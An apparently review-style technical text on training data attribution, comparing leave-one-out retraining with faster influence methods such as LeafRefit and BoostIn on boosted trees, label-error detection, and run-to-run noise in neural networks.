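Brophy and colleagues made this comparison after leave-one-out retraining had performed poorly on their main tasks, often only slightly better than choosing examples at random. They picked 100 random test examples as targets. For each target, they ranked the training examples from most helpful to most harmful, then removed them one at a time, starting with the most helpful, and retrained after each removal. A better ranking should make the target's loss rise more.

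They did this with leave-one-out retraining, LeafRefit, random removal and BoostIn, a fast method of their own. BoostIn uses every tree in which a training example and the target share a leaf. For each tree, it estimates how much the example shifted the leaf's value and how much that shift changed the target's loss at that stage of training, then adds up the results across trees. Like LeafRefit, it treats the splits as fixed.

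The first removal raised the loss more under leave-one-out retraining than under any other method, as it must by definition. On average, removing the top two examples in the leave-one-out ranking raised the loss less than removing the first alone, and the loss then levelled off. Removals chosen by LeafRefit and BoostIn had less effect at first, but overtook those chosen by leave-one-out retraining as the number of removed examples grew. The main results come from LightGBM, and the same early spike appeared with other libraries and datasets.

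Removing the first example makes the original ranking out of date, so Brophy and colleagues also ran a version that recalculated all the scores after each removal. This improved every method except random removal. Leave-one-out retraining still tended to level off, and LeafRefit and BoostIn still overtook it.

The seed trays show how this can happen. In the table, a positive effect means that the target's loss rises:

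| Trays removed | Prediction for the target (%) | Effect after retraining | Sum of separate leave-one-out effects | Sum of separate LeafRefit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | – | – | – |
| One at 10 ml | 30.6 | +701 | +701 | −51 |
| One at 20 ml | 82.4 | +337 | +337 | +337 |
| One at 30 ml | 70.6 | −51 | −51 | −51 |
| Two at 10 ml | 34.0 | +513 | +1,402 | −102 |
| Two at 20 ml | 0 or 100 | at least +1,437 | +673 | +673 |

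Leave-one-out retraining ranks the four 10 ml trays highest. Removing one of them reverses the order of the two splits. Removing a second leaves the new order in place and only raises the average of the leaf that now contains the target, which brings the prediction a little closer to 60%. Removing the top two trays together therefore changes the prediction less than removing either one alone.

LeafRefit ranks the two 20 ml trays highest. Removing one has a moderate effect because the other is still in the training data and resembles the target. With both removed, the first tree separates the 10 ml trays from the 30 ml trays perfectly, and the model predicts either 0% or 100% for the target, depending on where the algorithm puts the threshold between 10 and 30 ml. LeafRefit's top two trays are therefore a much better pair to remove, even though its first choice is worse.

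Recalculating the leave-one-out effects after the first removal doesn't help here. Once a 10 ml tray is gone, removing any of the other nine would lower the loss, and the least bad choice is another 10 ml tray.

### Why the effects do not add up

Brophy and colleagues attribute these poor groups to structural change. They argue that methods that assume a fixed tree structure can leave out "the noisy effects of structural changes" and focus on training examples that resemble the target.

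To check that the structure did change, they counted the trees in which each training example shared a leaf with the target, before and after removing one example. They used the LightGBM model for Adult and chose the example to remove by leave-one-out retraining. The leaf an example falls into depends only on the splits, so if the splits had stayed the same, so would the counts for the remaining examples. The counts changed, both for one randomly chosen target and on average over 100 such targets.

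The counts can miss changes. In the seed-tray example, the target shares one leaf with the 10 ml trays and one with the 30 ml trays both before and after the removal, and only the order of the trees differs. However, the removed example was chosen for its large effect under leave-one-out retraining, so this check doesn't show how often an ordinary removal changes the structure. The 2,000 structure-changing examples that Sharchilev and colleagues drew from the same dataset are better evidence of that.

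As the four chairs showed, exact effects can fail to add up even in a model without any splits. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, identify two causes in linear regression. One cause is amplification. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, then removing all of them changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. For four copies with a leverage of 0.2, the group's effect is 16 times that of a single copy, whereas adding the separate effects would suggest 4. The other cause is cancellation, in which the two examples with the largest positive effects change the prediction less together than the stronger one does alone. This is the same pattern that Brophy and colleagues found with leave-one-out retraining's top two.

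So ranking examples one by one can produce a bad group even without structural change. But LeafRefit also ranks examples one by one, and Brophy and colleagues judged its choices by fully retraining the model, with the splits free to change. If scoring examples separately were the only problem, LeafRefit would not be expected to do better. Its advantage must come from ignoring structural changes when ranking examples.

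One reason may be that the effects of removing examples nearly add up within a fixed leaf. In the earlier leaf of 50 examples, removing one example with a residual of 2.0 lowered the leaf's value by 0.0033, and removing two such examples would lower it by 0.0067. The effects of changed splits don't add up this way. Each leave-one-out score measures a change from the original model, but after the first removal the model is different, and the near-ties that produced the other high scores may be gone.

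Choosing the top examples from a long ranking probably makes this worse, because it favours examples whose removal changes an important split. Some examples disturb trees far more than others. Brophy and Lowd's system for deleting examples from forests was 257 times as fast as retraining when they deleted random examples, on average over 14 datasets. When they deleted the most disruptive of 1,000 candidates each time, it was only 52 times as fast, because it had to rebuild much more.

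Removing a larger group also changes many splits, whichever examples it contains. When Lin and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the data or more, the second-best split at a node usually replaced the best one. Knowing which split a single example would have changed is of little use in that case, because many splits change anyway.

### What the experiment says about greedy selection

A greedy method builds a group by taking the example that looks best at each step, and never puts one back. When its scores are recalculated after each removal, leave-one-out retraining is the most accurate greedy method possible for a deterministic learner, because it measures the effect of every possible next removal exactly. Brophy and colleagues' experiment shows that a method with less accurate scores can still choose a better group.

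Recalculating does help in other models. Hu and colleagues compared greedy selection with and without it on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, and recalculating did better at every group size they tried. They also proved that it always fails when the most influential single example does not belong to the most influential group, because the first choice is wrong and no later step can undo it. The 10 ml trays are an example, since the most influential pair is the two 20 ml trays.

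In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) measure how much such mistakes matter in simple regressions, using a fast algorithm that finds the most influential group exactly. They compared its results with those of greedy selection on seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). The greedy groups often had different members from the most influential ones but nearly as large an effect. In a trial from Mongolia, however, one early choice left the greedy group's effect well below the largest possible, and the gap grew as the method removed more people.

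Nobody has a comparable algorithm for boosted trees. LeafRefit and BoostIn found better groups than leave-one-out retraining did, but nobody knows how far those groups were from the best possible ones.

The experiment also varied only how the methods scored examples, not how easily the trees changed. A more direct test of the explanation would repeat the experiment on models whose splits change more or less easily, for instance by varying the number of candidate splits. If structural change is the cause, leave-one-out retraining should fall less far behind as the trees become more stable. More stable trees can be nearly as accurate. When Brophy and Lowd replaced the splits in the top ten layers of every tree in their bank-marketing forest with random ones, which hardly ever change when an example is removed, the test error rose by only about 0.35 percentage points.

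## Leave-one-out against cheaper methods at removal and relabelling

Brophy and colleagues ran their one-at-a-time removals to explain a puzzling result from a larger comparison. They had tested leave-one-out retraining and seven other methods on five tasks, some removing training examples and others changing their labels. Leave-one-out retraining did poorly throughout. BoostIn, which took about a second or less on every dataset they timed, came first or close to first on most tasks.

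### How the cheaper methods score an example

LeafInfluence, which Sharchilev and colleagues introduced together with LeafRefit, adapts the influence function to boosted trees. It calculates how fast each leaf value changes as one example's weight changes. Like LeafRefit, it follows these changes through to the last tree. It then multiplies the total change in the target's prediction by the slope of the target's loss. A tiny change in weight can't reverse the order of two splits with different gains, so keeping the splits fixed is exact here. It becomes an assumption again when someone uses the result to predict the effect of removing the example entirely.

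Tracking every example's prediction through every tree is slow, so the single-point version, LeafInfSP, tracks only the prediction for the example it is scoring and leaves out the effect on its neighbours.

BoostIn adapts TracIn, a method for neural networks. When a network trains on one example at a time, each update slightly changes the loss on the target, and TracIn credits that change to the example used in the update. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the target's loss during training. Real networks train on batches, so in practice TracIn uses copies of the network saved at several points in training. For each copy, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the training example's gradient and the target's gradient, then adds up the results. A positive dot product means that a step to lower the loss on one example also lowers the loss on the other.

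BoostIn treats each tree as one update. If $M$ is the set of trees in which the training example and the target share a leaf, the score is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \eta\,\frac{g_m + h_m v_m}{H_m + \lambda}\;\ell'_m.$$

Here $g_m$ and $h_m$ are the first and second derivatives of the training example's loss with respect to its prediction just before tree $m$, and $H_m$ is the sum of the second derivatives over the leaf. The leaf's value before the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks it is $v_m$, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation constant. The last factor, $\ell'_m$, is the slope of the target's loss just after the tree. With half the squared error as the loss and no regularisation, each term becomes

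$$\eta\,\frac{r - \bar r}{k}\;e,$$

where $r$ is the example's residual, $\bar r$ is the average residual of the $k$ examples in the leaf, and $e$ is how far the target's prediction is still below its label.

The earlier leaf has 50 examples with an average residual of 0.4, and one of them has a residual of 2.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, that example raises the leaf's contribution by about 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.4)/50 = 0.0032. If the prediction for the target is still 0.86 too low after this tree, the tree adds 0.0032 × 0.86, or about 0.0028, to the example's score.

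Now suppose that the same 50 examples share a leaf in all 100 trees of a model, and that the prediction for the target ends up 0.5 too low. The formulas then give these scores, again for half the squared error:

| Method | Score of the example |
|---|---|
| LeafRefit (exact with the splits fixed) | 0.017 |
| LeafInfluence | 0.016 |
| LeafInfSP | 0.145 |
| BoostIn | 0.172 |

BoostIn's score is about ten times too large. Removing the example lowers the leaf's value in the first tree, which leaves larger residuals for the other 49 examples, and later trees correct most of this. LeafInfluence includes this correction, while BoostIn and LeafInfSP omit most or all of it. Only the order of the scores matters for choosing examples, and in this leaf the error multiplies every score by nearly the same factor. In a real model, each example shares its leaf with different examples from tree to tree, so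 the error can also change the order.

BoostIn and LeafInfSP also use the target's error from different points in training. LeafInfSP uses the finished model's error, so under squared error every training example scores zero if the model predicts the target perfectly. BoostIn uses the error after each tree. In the same example, it would still give a score of 0.012 for a perfectly predicted target, because the training example brought the prediction closer early on.

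TREX and TreeSim measure the similarity between examples by the leaves they share. Each shared leaf adds $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the number of training examples in the leaf, so sharing a leaf of 5 examples counts 100 times as much as sharing a leaf of 50. TreeSim scores a training example by its similarity to the target, with a positive sign if their labels match and a negative sign otherwise. TREX trains a simpler model to imitate the boosted one, using the leaves each example falls into as input. The simpler model's prediction is a sum with one term per training example. Each term is the example's similarity to the target times a weight that grows with the simpler model's error on that example. To score an example, TREX subtracts its term from the prediction and measures how the target's loss changes.

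### Running times

TreeSim, BoostIn, LeafInfSP and TREX need only the one trained model, plus TREX's imitation of it. The other methods have to train or adjust many models. Brophy and colleagues measured how long each method took to score all the training examples for one target, including preparation, without running anything in parallel. The table gives their times in seconds for three datasets, with the number of examples in each:

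| Method | German credit (1,000) | Spam emails (4,601) | Credit card (30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSim | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BoostIn | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| LeafInfSP | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| TREX | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Subset retraining | 101 | 2,724 | 449 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 21 | 3,064 | 3,250 |
| LeafInfluence | 48 | 6,313 | 33,430 |
| LeafRefit | 70 | 7,935 | 35,359 |

On the credit-card data, BoostIn was about 15,000 times as fast as leave-one-out retraining. The gap narrows when the retrained models are kept and used to score many targets, because most of the computation is in the retraining. Subset retraining used 4,000 models regardless of dataset size, so it was slower than leave-one-out on the smallest datasets and faster on most of the larger ones.

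### Five tasks

The comparison covers 22 tabular datasets, ranging in size from 768 buildings to 250,000 tweets. Thirteen are for binary classification, eight are for regression, and one is for classifying dry beans by variety. Brophy and colleagues trained models with LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for nine datasets, so the main results come from the 13 smaller ones. The other methods' relative performance was similar across all 22, except that subset retraining did less well on the large datasets.

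In each task, every method put the training examples in order. Brophy and colleagues then changed the examples at the top, retrained the model and measured the result:

| Task | Change to the training data | Share changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for one target | Remove the most helpful examples | 0.1% to 2% | Loss on the target |
| Label edits for one target | Give the most helpful examples a chosen label | 0.1% to 2% | Loss on the target |
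| Removal for many targets | Remove the most helpful examples | 5% to 50% | Loss on other test examples |
| Label noise for many targets | Give the most helpful examples random labels | 5% to 50% | Loss on other test examples |
| Finding flipped labels | Inspect the most harmful examples and correct their labels | 5% to 30% inspected | Flipped labels found |

For removal with a single target, they repeated the test on 100 random targets per dataset. LeafRefit had the best average rank, followed by BoostIn and LeafInfluence, which ranked close together. BoostIn raised the loss slightly more on average than any other method. Leave-one-out retraining did only marginally better than removing examples at random. It can't be beaten when a single example is removed, but with 10,000 training examples, even the smallest batch contains ten.

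The order changed when they edited labels instead. For yes-or-no problems, they gave the chosen examples the opposite of the label the model predicted for the target. For numerical problems, they used half or one and a half times the average label, whichever was on the opposite side of the average from the target's prediction. LeafRefit again ranked highest, but LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim now also ranked above BoostIn, though BoostIn raised the loss about as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim did. Leave-one-out retraining again did poorly, even though it had measured the exact effect of each single edit.

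To choose examples for many targets, Brophy and colleagues added up each training example's scores over a random tenth of the test set and measured the loss on the rest. BoostIn and LeafInfSP ranked well above all the other methods, including LeafRefit. Removing the examples BoostIn chose increased the loss 2.2 times as much as removing random examples did, and removing those LeafInfSP chose increased it 1.7 times as much. The same two methods led when they measured accuracy instead of loss.

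BoostIn also did clearly best when they gave the top examples random labels. LeafInfSP, which came closest to BoostIn at removal, did less well here. When they measured accuracy, TreeSim did about as well as BoostIn. They point out that an attacker could use BoostIn to choose which training labels to corrupt.

For the last task, they flipped the labels of a random 40% of the training examples and ranked the examples from most to least harmful. A reviewer who inspects 30% of the data would find about 30% of the flipped labels in a random order and 75% in a perfect one. BoostIn and LeafInfSP ranked highest, slightly ahead of a rule that uses no influence scores and checks the examples with the highest loss first, but all three found about the same number of flipped labels. Leave-one-out retraining beat random inspection but was again among the weaker methods, even though it took thousands of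 times as much computation on most datasets.

The methods that did well also produced similar scores. Scores from BoostIn, LeafInfSP, TREX and TreeSim correlated with each other, as did those from LeafRefit and LeafInfluence. Leave-one-out scores correlated only weakly with all of them, so BoostIn's results can't come from estimating leave-one-out effects well.

### Why relabelling favours different examples

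Brophy and colleagues had to adapt most of the methods to handle label edits. For leave-one-out retraining, they changed one example's label instead of removing the example, then retrained. This takes one retraining per example when there are two classes, the same as removal, but it would take six per example to cover every possible new label for the seven varieties of bean. LeafRefit does the same but keeps the splits fixed.

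The derivative-based methods only estimate removal, but their formulas can also score an example that isn't in the training data. Changing a label amounts to removing the example and adding a copy $z_i^*$ with the new label. The estimate is therefore the difference between two scores:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i \to z_i^*, z_t) \approx \mathcal{I}(z_i, z_t) - \mathcal{I}(z_i^*, z_t).$$

Removal and relabelling can have very different effects even in one leaf. Suppose a leaf predicts the share of "yes" labels among its 50 training examples, and 45 of them are "yes":

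| Example | Prediction after removing it (%) | Prediction after flipping its label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| A "yes" | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| A "no" | 91.8 | 92.0 |

Removing a "no" moves the prediction nine times as far as removing a "yes", because the "no" is further from the average. Flipping either label moves the prediction by two points. An example the model already predicts well is therefore a poor choice for removal but as good as any other for relabelling.

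The same thing happens in BoostIn's formula. With the usual log loss, the first derivative is the predicted probability minus the label, and the second derivative doesn't depend on the label. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels everything in the numerator except the difference between the old and new labels. An example's score then depends on whether its label would change and which leaves it shares with the target, but no longer on how well the model had fitted it. TreeSim already measures almost the same thing, which may be why it and TREX moved up the ranking for label edits.

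Relabelling an example, like removing it, can change the model's structure on retraining. In a yes-or-no problem, flipping the label of an example that the model predicts with 99% confidence changes its residual from 0.01 to −0.99. That can change which of two nearly tied splits wins, even when removing the same example would not.

In simpler models, as in neural networks, an example's influence depends on the type of change made to it. Li and colleagues computed exact effects for a logistic regression trained on pictures of clothing, and found that the ranking of examples by the effect of removing them differed from the ranking by the effect of giving them extra weight. Approximation error can't explain the difference, so a method could be right about one change and still be a poor guide to another.

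### Finding wrong labels with other models

Leave-one-out retraining is also weak at finding wrong labels for some models other than boosted trees. Ghorbani and Zou tried it on three datasets with mislabelled examples, each with a different model, and inspected the examples from least to most valuable. It worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was about as good as random inspection for the other two models. In all three cases, they found the wrong labels sooner with Shapley values.

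In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eleven methods. They flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels in training sets of 1,000 examples, trained logistic regressions, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Leave-one-out retraining was no better than random at finding the flipped labels. The best method was Data-OOB, which trains many models on bootstrap samples and checks each example's label against the predictions of models that did not train on it. On one dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random scores. The F1 score combines the share of flipped labels that a method finds with the share of the labels it flags that were actually flipped.

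A likely cause of this failure is that value was measured by accuracy on a validation set. Removing one example in 1,000 will often leave accuracy unchanged, in which case the example scores zero whether its label is right or wrong. Structural change can't be the cause, because a logistic regression has no splits. The way Jiang and colleagues flagged suspect examples may have made the result worse. They divided the scores into two clusters and flagged the lower one, so a few extreme scores could shift the boundary. The random baseline had an F1 score of about 0.29, which is what flagging a random half of the examples would give when 20% of the labels are wrong.

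They also removed the most valuable examples and retrained, as Brophy and colleagues did with boosted trees. Leave-one-out retraining did slightly better than random. Data-OOB, which was the best at finding wrong labels, was often worse than random here. It can identify examples whose labels look right, but thousands of ordinary examples fit that description, and removing a few of them does little harm. *LossVal* (2024) also reports that no method was best overall. In its experiments, Data-OOB was good at finding wrong class labels but did poorly on regression and on errors in the inputs.

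Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for larger networks, so most recent work on wrong labels compares only methods that need less computation. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that influence functions found over 90% of the mislabelled handwritten digits in MNIST, with fewer than 1% false positives. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correctly labelled images. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) describes a way to make influence estimates more reliable. This method found wrong labels better than TracIn and several influence-function methods at every noise level tested.

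How well a method finds wrong labels also depends on which output it tries to explain. Li and colleagues gave 20% of 45,000 small photographs wrong labels, trained a neural network on the full set, and used TracIn to rank the photographs by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 images with trusted labels. When they measured harm by the loss, 54% of the tenth ranked most harmful had wrong labels. When they used the network's raw score for the correct class instead, 83% did. Removing the top tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with the loss and by 3.2 points with the raw score. For an influence-function method, the raw score was worse than the loss at picking the top tenth, so neither measure was better for both methods.

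They found an even sharper contrast when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that didn't match the question. Measuring the score of the answer worked best for finding the wrong answers, while measuring the loss on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. Leave-one-out retraining also requires choosing which output to measure, and exact retraining can't make up for choosing the wrong one.

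Another approach needs no trusted examples. Zhu and Cangelosi rank examples by self-influence, the effect that each has on its own loss. When similar examples contradict a wrong label, the model has to learn that label mostly from the mislabelled example itself, so giving the example more weight lowers its loss a lot. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) describes self-influence as the original influence-based signal for finding wrong labels. Leave-one-out retraining might do better here than in the five tasks, because memorised examples have large effects on themselves. But rare examples with correct labels do too, so someone still has to check the examples that rank highly.

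Checking the examples with the highest loss is much simpler, and for boosted trees it is hard to beat. Sharchilev and colleagues flipped thousands of labels in each of three datasets, and ranking examples by the probability that the model gave to the opposite label found the flipped ones slightly better than their own influence methods did. The influence methods were more useful for repairing particular predictions, where a general list of suspicious labels doesn't show which of them caused the error. When they took 50 test examples that the flipped labels had damaged most and removed the training examples that looked most harmful to each, the influence methods reduced the loss far more than the alternatives did.

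High loss should be a weaker sign of a wrong label in a network that has memorised its wrong labels, because its loss on those examples is close to zero. Data-OOB avoids this problem by scoring each example only with models that were not trained on it.

### Whether the tasks are fair to leave-one-out retraining

Four of the five tasks change many examples at once, but leave-one-out retraining is meant to measure only the effect of removing one. Brophy and colleagues acknowledge that ranking examples individually only approximates the most influential group.

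Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that, without any assumptions about how a model's performance depends on its data, no rule based on Shapley values alone can be guaranteed to do better than guessing which of two training sets would give the better model. In their example, three data owners each have a Shapley value of one third, both when they all own different data and when two of them own the same data. All pairs of owners are equally good in the first case, but in the second, the two with the same data are a worse choice than either of them with the third.

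Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out scores. These scores depend only on how a learner performs when trained on the full training set and on each of the $n$ sets that lack one example. For 20 examples, that is 21 of about a million possible training sets. Two learners could perform identically when trained on those 21 sets and differ on all the others, so the scores alone can't determine which pair of examples to remove.

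This is a worst case, and it applies equally to BoostIn and LeafRefit, which also give each example a single score but did better on the same tasks. So the objection is a good defence of leave-one-out retraining as a measure of single effects, but it doesn't explain why leave-one-out retraining should rank examples worse than those methods do. Shapley values are single scores too. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou used estimated values to decide which of 2,000 new patients to add to a medical training set of 1,000. Choosing by leave-one-out scores improved the model less than choosing by Shapley values.

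The objection is weakest for finding flipped labels. Each inspected label is right or wrong whatever else is on the list, so a method doesn't have to predict how examples act as a group. Wang and colleagues show that Shapley values separate clean examples from bad ones perfectly if replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, whatever else is in the training set. Under the same condition, every clean example's exact leave-one-out score is at least as high as every bad one's. Removing a bad example and removing a clean one leave training sets that differ only in which of the two they still contain, and the set that keeps the clean example must give a model at least as good.

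Leave-one-out retraining could therefore have done well on this task, but it did not with either boosted trees or logistic regression. "At least level" allows ties, which are common when the measure is accuracy. Boosted trees can also break the condition, because removing a good example can reverse a near-tied split and happen to improve the predictions. In Brophy and colleagues' test, 40% of the labels were wrong, which may have made such accidents more common than in an ordinary dataset. But Jiang and colleagues found that leave-one-out retraining also did poorly in logistic regression with as few as 5% of the labels flipped.

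Some researchers have therefore graded attribution methods on practical tasks instead of on agreement with leave-one-out retraining. K and Søgaard added a small visual mark to 100 training images of one handwritten character and labelled them as a different character, so that the network learned to misread marked images. A good method should trace those misreadings back to the 100 marked images. With scores averaged over 20 networks, all the methods they tested did this for digits, but only TracIn and a score based on the angle between gradients did it for a second set of characters.

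Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) do the same for language models in *DATE-LM*. They think leave-one-out retraining takes too much compute for these models and isn't enough to show whether a method is useful. One of their tasks is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The methods did much worse when the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples but train the model to do the opposite. No attribution method was best on every task, and a simple classifier that didn't use attribution sometimes did as well or better.

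## How much neural networks vary from one training run to the next

Leave-one-out effects in boosted trees can be erratic, but they are repeatable if training uses no random sampling. Neural networks trained on the same data also vary from one run to the next, and this variation can be much larger than the effect of removing one example.

### Where the variation comes from

Many training programs draw random starting weights, shuffle the examples before each pass through the data (an epoch), and randomly alter the examples, for instance by flipping or cropping pictures. Some networks also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step.

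Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied these sources one at a time. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source, keeping the others fixed:

| Source varied | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) | Standard deviation of average test loss | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
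| Starting weights | 0.23 | 0.0074 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 0.0082 | 10.6% |
| Flips and crops | 0.23 | 0.0072 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.0083 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 0.0072 | 10.7% |

Any one of the four sources of noise produces nearly all the variation by itself. If each added a separate, equal share, all four together would give about twice the standard deviation of one.

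The variation in the GPU row comes from rounding, not from anything random by design. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, which may finish in a different order each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 short training runs of a small network, differing only in this rounding, produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

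Fixing the random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random draws, doesn't guarantee the same network. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones, so fixing the seeds removed less than half of the variance. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that two runs on a CPU can match exactly, but that on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps even with everything else fixed. Many GPU libraries have a deterministic mode, which Summers and Dinneen found made training about 15% slower. But *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that this mode only makes runs match on the same type of GPU. Training on two different types can still produce networks with similar accuracy but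 quite different predictions.

Accuracy on a whole test set hides most of this variation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Yet the networks classified one test picture correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Errors on different pictures were almost independent, so they largely cancelled out in the average. A leave-one-out effect often concerns a single target, so there is no average in which the variation can cancel out. For the first of those pictures, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the standard deviation between runs is 0.48, or 48 percentage points, more than 300 times that of the overall accuracy.

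The effect of a change in the data is hard to detect unless it is large compared with this noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained networks on many random subsets of a dataset, several times on each. They estimated the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance from changing the subset. The median ratio over targets was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

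Those ratios are for large changes to the data, and removing one example is a far smaller change. If each subset holds half of 50,000 images and the images' effects simply add up, the variance between subsets is about 12,500 times the typical squared effect of one image. With a ratio of 3.43, the standard deviation between runs would be about 200 times the typical leave-one-out effect.

### Measuring the noise against leave-one-out effects

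Nguyen and colleagues measured both quantities directly, on datasets small enough to leave out each training image in turn. One had 150 MNIST images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each full dataset and each version with one image missing, they trained a network with two convolutional layers ten times and saved it after each of the last five epochs. This gave 50 models per version and took about 1,500 training runs in total for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

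They then tested, for each pair of a training and a test image, whether the average leave-one-out effect differed from zero. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. By convention, p-values below 0.05 count as significant. When the starting weights varied between runs, the mean p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When only the batch order varied, it was 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for CIFAR-10, though their full list of experiments gives the last figure as 0.623. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often dominates the effect of a single image, and that starting weights contribute more noise than batch order.

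This seems to contradict the finding that varying any one source of randomness produces nearly all the noise, but the length of training may explain the difference. With batches of 32, the digit networks trained for 75 steps and the CIFAR-10 networks for 480. Jordan's 64-epoch runs lasted 6,400 steps, and varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, against 0.160 with everything varied. After 4 epochs, or 400 steps, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. Sources can therefore contribute different amounts of noise in short training, but these differences mostly disappear with longer training.

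Nguyen and colleagues also report that larger models gave less reliable effects. The clearest case is a vision transformer, a larger type of network, which was pretrained on other images and in which they trained only small added layers. When only the batch order varied, its mean p-value on the digits was 0.786, against 0.025 for the two-layer network. The higher p-value could come from a smaller effect rather than more noise. Because of its pretraining, the transformer may depend less on any one new image. After training on 500 images, it classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 36% for the small network.

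Their evidence on depth is weaker. They report that adding a third layer to the small network also raised the mean p-value on the digits, though by less, from 0.025 to 0.370. However, according to their full list of experiments, the three-layer network's runs had different starting weights. If that list is right, the comparable figure for the two-layer network is 0.331, and the extra layer made almost no difference.

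Dataset size had no consistent effect either. With different starting weights, the mean p-value for digits was 0.058 with 30 training images, 0.714 with 90 and 0.374 with 180. For CIFAR-10, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.70 with 100 to 600 images. On the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, the mean was 0.761, though Nguyen and colleagues could test only 1,000 pairs. A high value is expected there because each image's effect shrinks as the dataset grows.

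Some pairs of images had low p-values in every experiment with the convolutional networks, and fixing the starting weights made such pairs more common. The transformer had practically none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for these low-noise pairs. Anyone following this advice should check the chosen pairs on new training runs, because with 250,000 pairs even a perfect test would give about 12,500 p-values below 0.05 by chance.

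### A problem with the p-values

Nguyen and colleagues describe a test that uses 100 losses for each pair of images, 50 from models trained with the training image and 50 from models trained without it. They took all 2,500 differences between the two groups and divided the variance of these differences by 2,500 to get the squared standard error of the mean. The test is flawed because this calculation treats the differences as independent, which they aren't, since they come from only 100 models.

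Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the loss from model to model. Their formula gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{2500}} \approx 0.028\,s.$$

If all 100 models were independent, the correct value would be $\sqrt{2s^2/50}$, or $0.2s$, which is seven times as large. But the five models saved from one run are probably very similar. If they were identical, each side would have only ten independent models, and the correct value would be about $0.45s$, 16 times as large.

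When there is no effect, a calibrated test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, a standard error seven times too small would lower the mean to about 0.09 and put 78% of the p-values below 0.05. A standard error 16 times too small would lower the mean to about 0.04. The 0.025 for digits is therefore not much lower than pure noise might produce. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from it that almost every training image consistently influences every test image, a much stronger claim than it can support. They also compared every removal with the same 50 models trained on all the data. If those models happened to do unusually well on a target, all the training images would look helpful to it.

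The high averages are harder to explain, because independent runs should never produce a mean of 0.692 with this formula, whether or not there is a real effect. The published values may come from a different calculation, or the runs may not have been independent. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the starting weights, they used the same ten sets of weights with and without each image. If two runs from the same start ended up with nearly the same loss, most of the variation between starts would cancel in the average effect but not in the standard error, which also includes differences between runs with different starts.

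The mean p-value could exceed 0.5 in this way only if the losses of paired runs had a correlation of at least 0.98, which is conceivable for a shallow network after 480 steps. The high p-values would then be poor evidence that noise hides the effects, because a test on the paired differences could detect much smaller effects. The experiment still shows large differences between runs with different starts, but its p-values do not reliably measure how many leave-one-out effects are real.

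### Comparing scores across seeds

K and Søgaard used a simpler check that doesn't depend on a significance test. They calculated leave-one-out effects for every training image, recalculated them with one aspect of training changed, and compared the two sets of scores. They did this on two datasets, one with 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST and the other with about 800 of the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a similar collection. The networks were simple and got at least 95% of the test images right.

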